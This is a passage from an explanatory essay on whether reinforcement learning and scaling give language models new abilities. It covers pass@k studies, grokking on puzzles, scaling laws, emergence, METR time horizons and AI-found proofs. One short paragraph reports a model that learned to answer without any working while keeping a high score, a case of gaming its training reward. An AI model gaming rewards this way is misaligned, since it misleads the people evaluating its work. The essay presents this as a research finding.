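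*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also makes a theoretical argument for a limit. It describes a model that training makes more reliable on its existing successes, but which loses access to other correct solutions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory as an argument that this kind of training cannot take a model beyond the base model's representational limits. The intuition is that the algorithm learns from solutions the model samples, so it cannot reinforce a solution that never turns up. At the 768 attempts per training step used in *RL Grokking Recipe*, a solution with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt would turn up about once in 1,300 steps.

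That reasoning implies that some discoveries would be extremely slow, but not that they are impossible, since training on other problems may raise the chance of making them. Wu and colleagues seem to have become less certain. The subtitle of their paper was originally "Why RLVR may not escape its origin" (RLVR is the abbreviation for this kind of training), but it now has "May or May Not" in place of "may not".

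### Getting more from the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model's probabilities, someone should be able to sharpen them without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would then have about 87%, 11% and 2%. There are too many possible answers to do this calculation exactly, so their program approximates it. It writes part of an answer, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses between the old and new versions based on the probabilities the base model gives them, without checking whether either is correct.

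On MATH500, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO. On a programming test it scored 57.3%, against 53.7% for the trained version, although that version had trained only on mathematics. The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Making each choice of token less random achieved much of the gain with less computation, raising accuracy on MATH500 to 69.0%.

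Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 29 school word problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This result fits sharpening well, but the original model already solved the problems 23.5% of the time on a single try, so they were too easy to reveal a new ability.

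In a similar model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from better mathematics. The scoring program accepted an answer only if the model put it inside a prescribed marker. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Over another 2,000 training steps, the share correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model did eventually get better at solving the problems.

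### Tasks that start from zero

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing abilities comes from tasks that the base model practically always fails. *ProRL* (2025) made an early claim of this kind, after Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. Sun and colleagues report that this training expanded the model's abilities on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with two-dimensional arrangements of letters. They add that evidence for new abilities often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell how the model found a new strategy. Four of *ProRL*'s authors are now also listed on *The Invisible Leash*, so the two sides of this dispute overlap.

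Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language and invented new puzzles for it, so that no training text could contain the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

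Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. These 12,800 failures put its average chance of solving a puzzle below about one in 4,000 per try, and are much stronger evidence than 128 failures on a single puzzle.

Training with the usual pass/fail score produced no improvement, as expected from how GRPO calculates its updates. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. These scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with almost no program fully correct. They then switched back to the pass/fail score. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were correct, and then the success rate rose sharply. The final model solved the whole family of problems. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, after the late jumps that small networks show in arithmetic.

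This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could do in practice before. The model still had something to build on. The prompt explained the new language, and some of the base model's programs must have handled some tapes correctly, because otherwise there would have been nothing to give partial credit for. Training turned partly successful programs into fully successful ones without any human example of a solution. This counts as recombination only if the term is broad enough to include learning to solve a new type of puzzle.

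The recipe also has limits. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little, but the model never produced a correct program. In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It handled combinations it had not seen in training, such as a moving container with gravity, in 60–70% of cases, up from almost none before training. But its success rate stayed close to zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

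### A few decisions the base model would not make

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked within individual solutions for the gain from reinforcement learning. They compared the base Qwen3-4B model with a version they had trained with GRPO, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In a repeat of Karan and Du's experiment, sharpening without training helped a little on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On the 2024 AIME problems it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. The method also seems to work less well on long answers, since the share of AIME responses that ended without an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Better sampling can therefore rival reinforcement learning on easier problems, but it has not done so on hard ones.

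Zhang and colleagues then let the two models write solutions together. At each step, both models identified their most probable next token. If the two tokens matched, the base model chose a token as usual, and if they differed, the program used the trained model's token. They differed at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. In a typical solution of 6,200 tokens, 4% is still about 250 tokens, and each replacement changes the text that the base model continues from.

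Forcing the base model to begin its solutions with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to raise its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. The later choices contributed more. When the program used the trained model's tokens at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached 18.4%, compared with 14.7% when it used the base model's own most probable tokens. The trained model often paused to check its work, for instance for double counting, but inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made the base model perform worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make a model better at recognising when its reasoning has gone wrong.

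More surprisingly, the combination also did better on breadth, solving 67.5% of problems within 256 tries. The base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, and Yue and colleagues would expect those two to be about level. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model, but not quite over the base model. So the trained model had learned choices that were useful on problems it could not solve by itself, and its own pass@k understated how useful they were.

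These findings show that the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The base model wrote 96% of the successful solutions, so it already had most of the necessary skills. But it did not make the remaining choices well, even when the program gave it their locations. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show that training creates solutions unavailable to the base model.

### Where the information comes from

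In all these experiments, the model makes the attempts and something outside it judges them. How much the model can learn from these verdicts depends on how much they vary. By Shannon's formula, a verdict carries 1 bit of information if "right" and "wrong" are equally likely and the model cannot predict which it will get. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a verdict carries about 0.01 bits on average, and if every attempt fails it carries none. Partial credit worked on the sorting puzzles because it made the verdicts vary again.

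AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, is the clearest example of a system that learned only from the results of its own games. It started with random weights and the rules of Go, and trained on no human games. Its network took a board position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these to look ahead and choose a stronger move than the network would have chosen by itself. The system played each game against itself to the end, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the actual winner, and the improved network played the next round of games. The finished program won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

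Premise 3, in its narrow sense, is false for AlphaGo Zero, which had no recorded games to rearrange. People supplied the rules, the search method and the network design. All good play follows from the rules, so the system did not violate the data processing inequality. It improved by making what the rules implied usable.

In self-play, unlike in most other tasks, the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the results stay close to even and each game is informative, from the first random moves to superhuman play. Yue and colleagues name two further differences between Go and language. First, a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a language model makes thousands of choices, each among many thousands of tokens. Learning from random weights is then hopeless, so developers have to start with a pretrained model. Second, pretraining makes sensible attempts likely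 but also limits exploration, because most attempts that depart from the model's usual outputs are nonsense and score zero.

Among sources of reward, proof checkers are the most similar to Go. Lean checks proofs as reliably as the rules of a game determine the winner, and it can check proofs of statements that nobody has proved before. But a theorem's difficulty does not adjust to the model's ability, as the strength of a self-play opponent does. A model that fails every attempt gets the same result each time, so a person or program has to supply easier intermediate statements or find a way to reward partial progress. Sun and colleagues suggest checkers that grade individual steps.

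Code tests naturally offer partial credit, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong, because they check only what their designers thought to check. Models also find unintended ways to score well. In one long training run by Du and colleagues, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its score stayed high, because it had learned to give answers without any working.

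In proofs and most programming puzzles, as in Go, the problem statement already determines the right answer. In a real environment, a system can learn something that no text contains, such as the result of the coffee trial or the behaviour of a new material, and premise 2 then fails even in Shannon's sense. Yue and colleagues call repeated interaction with an environment a promising direction, because the training they studied judged each solution only once, at the end. Real experiments are slow and noisy, though, and people can run far fewer of them than a computer can play games of Go.

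### Which result to expect

Reinforcement learning is likely to sharpen the model's existing abilities when the base model already solves some of the problems, the score is pass or fail, and the training run is short. Most experiments on mathematics problems meet all three conditions. New abilities have appeared when researchers trained on one narrow family of tasks for hundreds of steps and gave the model some way to make progress before it had fully solved a task.

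The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it directly followed pretraining. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. The paper suggests that those solutions left the model little to discover. However, Yue and colleagues also started from base models in mathematics, and found that the base models still caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions when given more tries. A gain at 32 tries is not decisive, because the models Zhang and colleagues studied drew level only at 256.

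Training on easier tasks first can also help a model learn harder ones. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), problems at the edge of a model's abilities provide no signal, so the training needs some outside structure to reach them. Sun and colleagues also got their model to master the sorting puzzles by training it first on basic puzzles and then on pattern-matching puzzles. When they replaced the pattern-matching puzzles with equally difficult ones about comparing numbers, the model did not master the sorting puzzles.

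Repeated training weakens the contrast between sharpening and new ability. Suppose that one round raises a model's success rate on one kind of puzzle from one in 1,000 to nine in 10, and that this also raises its success rate on a harder kind from one in a million to one in 1,000. The next round can start from there. Each round only makes existing successes more frequent, but after several rounds the model solves problems that the base model would not have solved in any practical number of tries. AlphaGo Zero improved in much this way. Whether language models can do the same depends on whether a series of suitable steps exists, and the failure with the number puzzles shows that equal difficulty is not enough.

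Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because the comparison requires both the base model and its trained version, and the leading companies rarely release their base models. Some of it should hold at any size, since a large model also learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail and score the same. The number of attempts (k) a base model needs to catch up is a much poorer guide to larger models, because it varies with the test and the length of training even among small ones. A stronger base model will also have a small chance of solving many more problems, which gives reinforcement learning more problems to learn from.

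The leading companies also use a different kind of training, which includes long tasks with tools, where the model receives feedback along the way. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model past its base model. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 was the only model with any real success on the medium-difficulty Manufactoria puzzles. Its lead could come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both, and outsiders cannot tell which without access to the base model.

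## Whether larger scale brings new kinds of ability

Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time, and they have studied size most systematically. The scaling view draws on their findings that a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as the model grows and that some abilities show up only in large models. Hardly anyone disputes the curve, but researchers have argued since 2023 about whether the abilities really appear suddenly.

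### What scaling laws predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation, provided that the other two did not hold the model back. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor. For the number of parameters N, the law is

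L(N) = (c/N)^0.076

where L is the loss and c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent is 0.095 for the amount of text and 0.050 for computation.

These gains are dependable but require large increases in computation. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 0.89, which would lower a loss of 2.30 to 2.05, or a perplexity of 10 to 7.8. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

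Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a network of finite size and from a finite amount of training data.

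Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the computation use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

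The scaling "laws" are fits to experiments, and better experiments have changed them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier advice to unfinished training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the newer result, found that the published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly, although the rule of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion has held up. Developers don't follow this rule closely. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the rule recommends about 20. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a small model trained for longer takes less computing power to run afterwards.

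The more serious limitation is that these formulas predict the average loss over a large body of text, which can hide a large improvement on a small part of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 0.1% to near certainty, its loss on them falls by about 6.9, but its average loss falls by only 0.00007, so it could master arithmetic with no visible change in the loss curve.

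Taken alone, the curve is quite compatible with the reorganisation view. E is the loss of a perfect imitator of the text, and scaling moves a model towards it, which is how Zenil and colleagues describe pretraining. The curve doesn't show which abilities a model has to acquire as its loss falls.

Developers now also use much more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer, usually by writing out long workings. Karan and Du's sampling method used extra computation per answer to improve a base model without training it. Neither formula covers these gains, because both describe the loss on existing text. The scaling laws therefore don't guarantee further progress from today's methods.

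### Abilities that appear only in large models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and said that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it.

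Arithmetic is the standard example. Given a couple of worked examples in the prompt, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, and scores rose above that level at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Some techniques also had thresholds, such as asking a model to write out intermediate steps, which helped with word problems only above roughly 100 billion parameters.

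The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a major change to either. Critics have often treated the failures of current models as permanent limits, which was a mistake on this test. But one case doesn't show that greater scale will fix every failure.

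Wei and colleagues cautioned that better data or a different model design can lower the thresholds. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, but another group soon got the technique to work in smaller models of another type.

### How a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of these jumps to the way researchers score the answers. As with the long Tower of Hanoi solutions, if a model gets each of L steps right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer, its chance of success is p raised to the power L.

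| Accuracy on each step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

If a model's accuracy on each step improves from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing a 50-step task without a mistake rises from about 0.5% to about 60%, though few people would call the gain on each step a new ability. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not quite true.

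"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of different sizes on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When only perfect answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored better than chance. A short test can make a weak ability look absent, just as a few failed attempts can in a pass@k comparison.

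Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noticing that on six of their tasks the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that jumps also occur in multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, its score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the truth, moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, its jumps disappeared. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under either exact matching or multiple-choice grading.

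Schaeffer and colleagues' account makes the jumps less surprising, but the change in ability still matters in practice. A person who needs the answer to a 50-step calculation has no use for a model that succeeds once in 200 tries. The account also makes such changes easier to forecast, because researchers can extrapolate the smooth curve underneath the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes one method of this sort, which uses extra training on a task to make an ability appear in smaller models than usual. How much sooner it appears indicates whether models with up to four times the computation will have it without the extra training.

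### Jumps that survive a change of metric

By 2025 and 2026 most researchers had taken a position between those of the two papers. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in a network's activations during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such changes in very small models. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a team led by Zhengxiao Du found that some abilities appear when the pretraining loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when they use continuous metrics. The team therefore defines an emergent ability by a model's pretraining loss rather than its size.

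The best-understood example is the induction head, a small mechanism that forms inside transformers. If a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B, an induction head finds the earlier A B and raises the probability of C. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues tracked this in 2022. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, to see how much it gains from reading more context. This measure is continuous and has no pass/fail threshold, but it changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. The average loss showed only a small bump.

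To test whether one caused the other, Olsson's group changed the network's design so that the mechanism could form more easily. Deeper models then made the transition earlier. Single-layer models, which normally never learn to use context in this way, also learned to do so.

Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that emergent abilities are a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. That would make the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list less mysterious. But it raises the same question about in-context learning, part of which does seem to appear abruptly.

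In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how single abilities can appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly. They suggested that models learn many separate skills, each fairly suddenly, and that some skills are needed more often than others in the training text. Thousands of these small steps, happening at different times, add up to a smooth curve. The reverse happened in one controlled experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, where many parts of a network changed gradually and only their combined effect looked sudden.

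### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

Much of this dispute comes from a phrase that can describe a score, a use or a mechanism.

When "new" describes a score, it means that the score rises sharply beyond a certain scale. Some, but not all, of these jumps result from the metric. Even a real jump is little evidence for or against the view that deep learning only reorganises existing information, because that view is compatible with both gradual and sudden improvement.

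When it describes a use, "new" means that a task once useless to attempt with a model has become worth delegating to one. The evidence that larger models have brought new uses in this sense is overwhelming, and the table above shows why this doesn't require a sharp change inside the model. The evidence refutes the view that larger models only produce more fluent versions of the same output. It does not refute the reorganisation view, because tasks would also become worth delegating to a model that recombined known steps with fewer and fewer mistakes.

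The strongest case for the scaling view requires a larger network to calculate its answer by a different method from a smaller one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such an ability "mechanistically emergent" and asks for evidence from interventions, such as switching off part of the network to see whether the ability disappears. There is evidence of this kind against the narrow sense of premise 3, but most of it comes from small networks. The network that learned modular addition replaced its memorised sums with an exact method after longer training, with no change in size. Induction heads come closer to showing an effect of size, since deeper models form them and ordinary one-layer models do not. But an induction head copies a pattern from earlier in the text, which a defender of the reorganisation view could reasonably call rearrangement.

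Nobody has comparable evidence for the abilities people care most about, such as writing large programs. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### The record so far

The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon, published by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. These figures predate a correction in March that lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its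 tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch, the top score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The top score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, about twice as fast as before.

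The two measures agree quite well. In Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points of ECI correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months, which matches the usual reading of METR's chart.

These lines fit both the scaling view and the reorganisation view. Suppose that a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. A horizon of 3.5 minutes implies a chance of 18% a minute, 214 minutes implies 0.3%, and 16 hours implies 0.07%. On this simple assumption, the horizon could grow this much through fewer mistakes alone. The growth could equally come from better planning or new ways of noticing errors, which would be closer to what Amodei expects. We cannot tell which from the lines, because they record only whether a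 task was done. A long plateau would be evidence against the scaling view, but continued growth would be evidence against the reorganisation view only if its defenders had said in advance which tasks recombination cannot handle.

Equal distances on these charts may also not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. It is therefore much easier for a model's time horizon to grow from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

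Naam's main complaint is that the benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, AI at OpenAI could do tasks that take people about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates based on ECI were 33 and 41 times longer. METR had expected some gap, perhaps as much as tenfold, because it times skilled programmers who are new to the material, and experts in the material work faster. The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Real tasks often depend on facts that nobody wrote down, and even a capable model may fail without them.

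In November 2026, METR changed its test suite to one with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities have also become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

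This pattern is to be expected from the experiments on reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers can train on millions of scored attempts. There is no such score for choosing a good research question, or it comes only years later. The result counts against the broadest form of the scaling view, in which every ability improves together as models grow. But it is one snapshot, and the thresholds that Wei and colleagues collected are a reason not to read it as a permanent limit.

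### Doubters, and the people who expect scaling to continue

LeCun thinks language models are trained on the wrong objective. He would have a network learn from video and other sensory data by predicting a summary of what comes next, instead of the exact words or pixels. For instance, nobody can predict how each leaf of a tree will move in the wind, but it is easy to predict that the tree will sway. He calls this design the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). He pairs this "world model" with a second system that acts, observes the consequences and learns from them. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's version of the design moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun has started a company, AMI Labs, to develop the approach. So far, systems of this kind handle only fairly short and specific tasks.

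This stems from a complaint about how much experience machines need. The Transformer article's writer passed a driving test after about 50 hours of practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. The comparison is a little unfair, since a learner driver has already spent years watching the world, but LeCun would say that this is the kind of learning he wants to reproduce.

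JEPA is still a neural network that learns from data, but LeCun disagrees with the scaling camp about what it should predict. The orbit networks lend his view some support, because their training objective also shaped what they learned. On premise 2, a system that only watches video has the same limitation as the reader of the coffee survey, though the part of LeCun's design that acts on the world would avoid this limitation.

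Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, has less specific doubts. He says the field is back in an age of research, but he still expects to need very large computers. He and Amodei disagree about whether scaling up present methods is enough, and those methods have changed a good deal since 2020, for example with the move towards reinforcement learning. Transformer says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the sceptics' case as more of a hunch.

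People who expect progress to continue can now also argue that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a report by METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at published models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, but that the acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included.

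If METR is right, the finding supports the scaling view less than it seems to. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and very tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. That would be evidence for better methods, found with the help of models, and would fit Sutskever's view as well as Amodei's. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree with METR about the cause. Naam reports that in their analysis faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which would support the scaling view. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

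## New mathematical proofs as a test

Anthropic could keep METR's most useful evidence private, but anyone with a large enough computer can check a published formal proof. Unsolved problems in mathematics are an unusually clear test of premise 3, the claim that a trained model only rearranges what people have recorded, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. Whereas the coffee survey required measurements, finding a proof doesn't, because the axioms already determine what follows from them.

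Like the factors of 8051, a proof adds no information in Shannon's sense and almost none by Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program could find it by running the checker on every possible Lean file. In practice the search is hopeless, because with 100 possible symbols for each character, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible files of only 200 characters. Finding a proof without trying them all therefore adds usable information.

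In the broad sense of the word, every proof is a rearrangement, including every proof by a person. But mathematicians draw a real distinction between routine proofs and new ones.

### Three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, as when a chess player discovers a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

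The standard mathematical example of the third kind is non-Euclidean geometry. Euclid assumed that a straight line has exactly one parallel through any point not on it, which implies that the angles of any triangle add up to 180°. In the 19th century, mathematicians found consistent geometries without this assumption. On a globe, for instance, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles.

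However, mathematicians usually transform their field by defining a new kind of object that makes hard questions easier, within the existing axioms, rather than by adopting new axioms. So a proof that rests on the usual axioms may belong to any of the three kinds, and a computer check cannot show which.

If premise 3 holds in its narrow sense, models should manage at most simple combinations. AlphaGo Zero has already shown that a network can explore. The harder question is how far language models can combine or explore in real mathematics, and whether they ever do the third.

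### Results before November 2026

The clearest examples of exploration are counterexamples. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, reported a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. He found it with the model Claude Fable 5, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*.

The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials, such as the one that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this function. According to the conjecture, another polynomial function can always undo the original if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant (1 in this example). A single function that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture. Such a function may be very hard to find,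 but checking it takes only ordinary algebra.

A model from OpenAI had disproved another well-known conjecture in May. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time OpenAI could announce that a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, so a disproof has to show that some arrangements have more pairs than this growth rate allows.

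In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. The Hindustan Times describes the result as a "forced" version, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published forced breakdowns for related equations. Buckmaster credited their basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing forced breakdowns for several years, and said that no language model had proposed it. If so, his and Alpöge's results explored an approach that people had devised.

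OpenAI has formalised its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, but critics have questioned whether the code matches the paper. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what people intend. For example, nobody knows whether any odd number is "perfect", meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is. If someone mistakenly defined odd perfect numbers as also being divisible by 2, Lean would accept a very short proof that none exist. CzechCrunch notes that experts recently found shortcomings in some of OpenAI's published Lean proofs, either in how they stated the problem or in what they assumed.

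OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 706 significant results by Understanding AI's count. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they included claimed proofs of the Kakeya conjecture in two settings. The conjecture concerns how much space a needle needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for proving the standard three-dimensional version with Joshua Zahl. Their proof appeared in 2025, so a model could have drawn on it.

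A count of successes means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI reportedly posed about 4,000 problems and solved at least 372 (roughly 9%), and some of the papers have since needed correction or withdrawal. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which gives models a fixed budget for each problem, also shows a low success rate, much lower than someone who had read only the announcements would expect.

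A low success rate matters less in mathematics than it would elsewhere. Lean can pick out the one correct proof among hundreds of attempts, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The low rate is evidence against any claim that current models can prove whatever they are given, but it doesn't rule out that some of their successful proofs are new.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

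The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler found in the 18th century that the zeta function equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for every prime number p, so the function encodes the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

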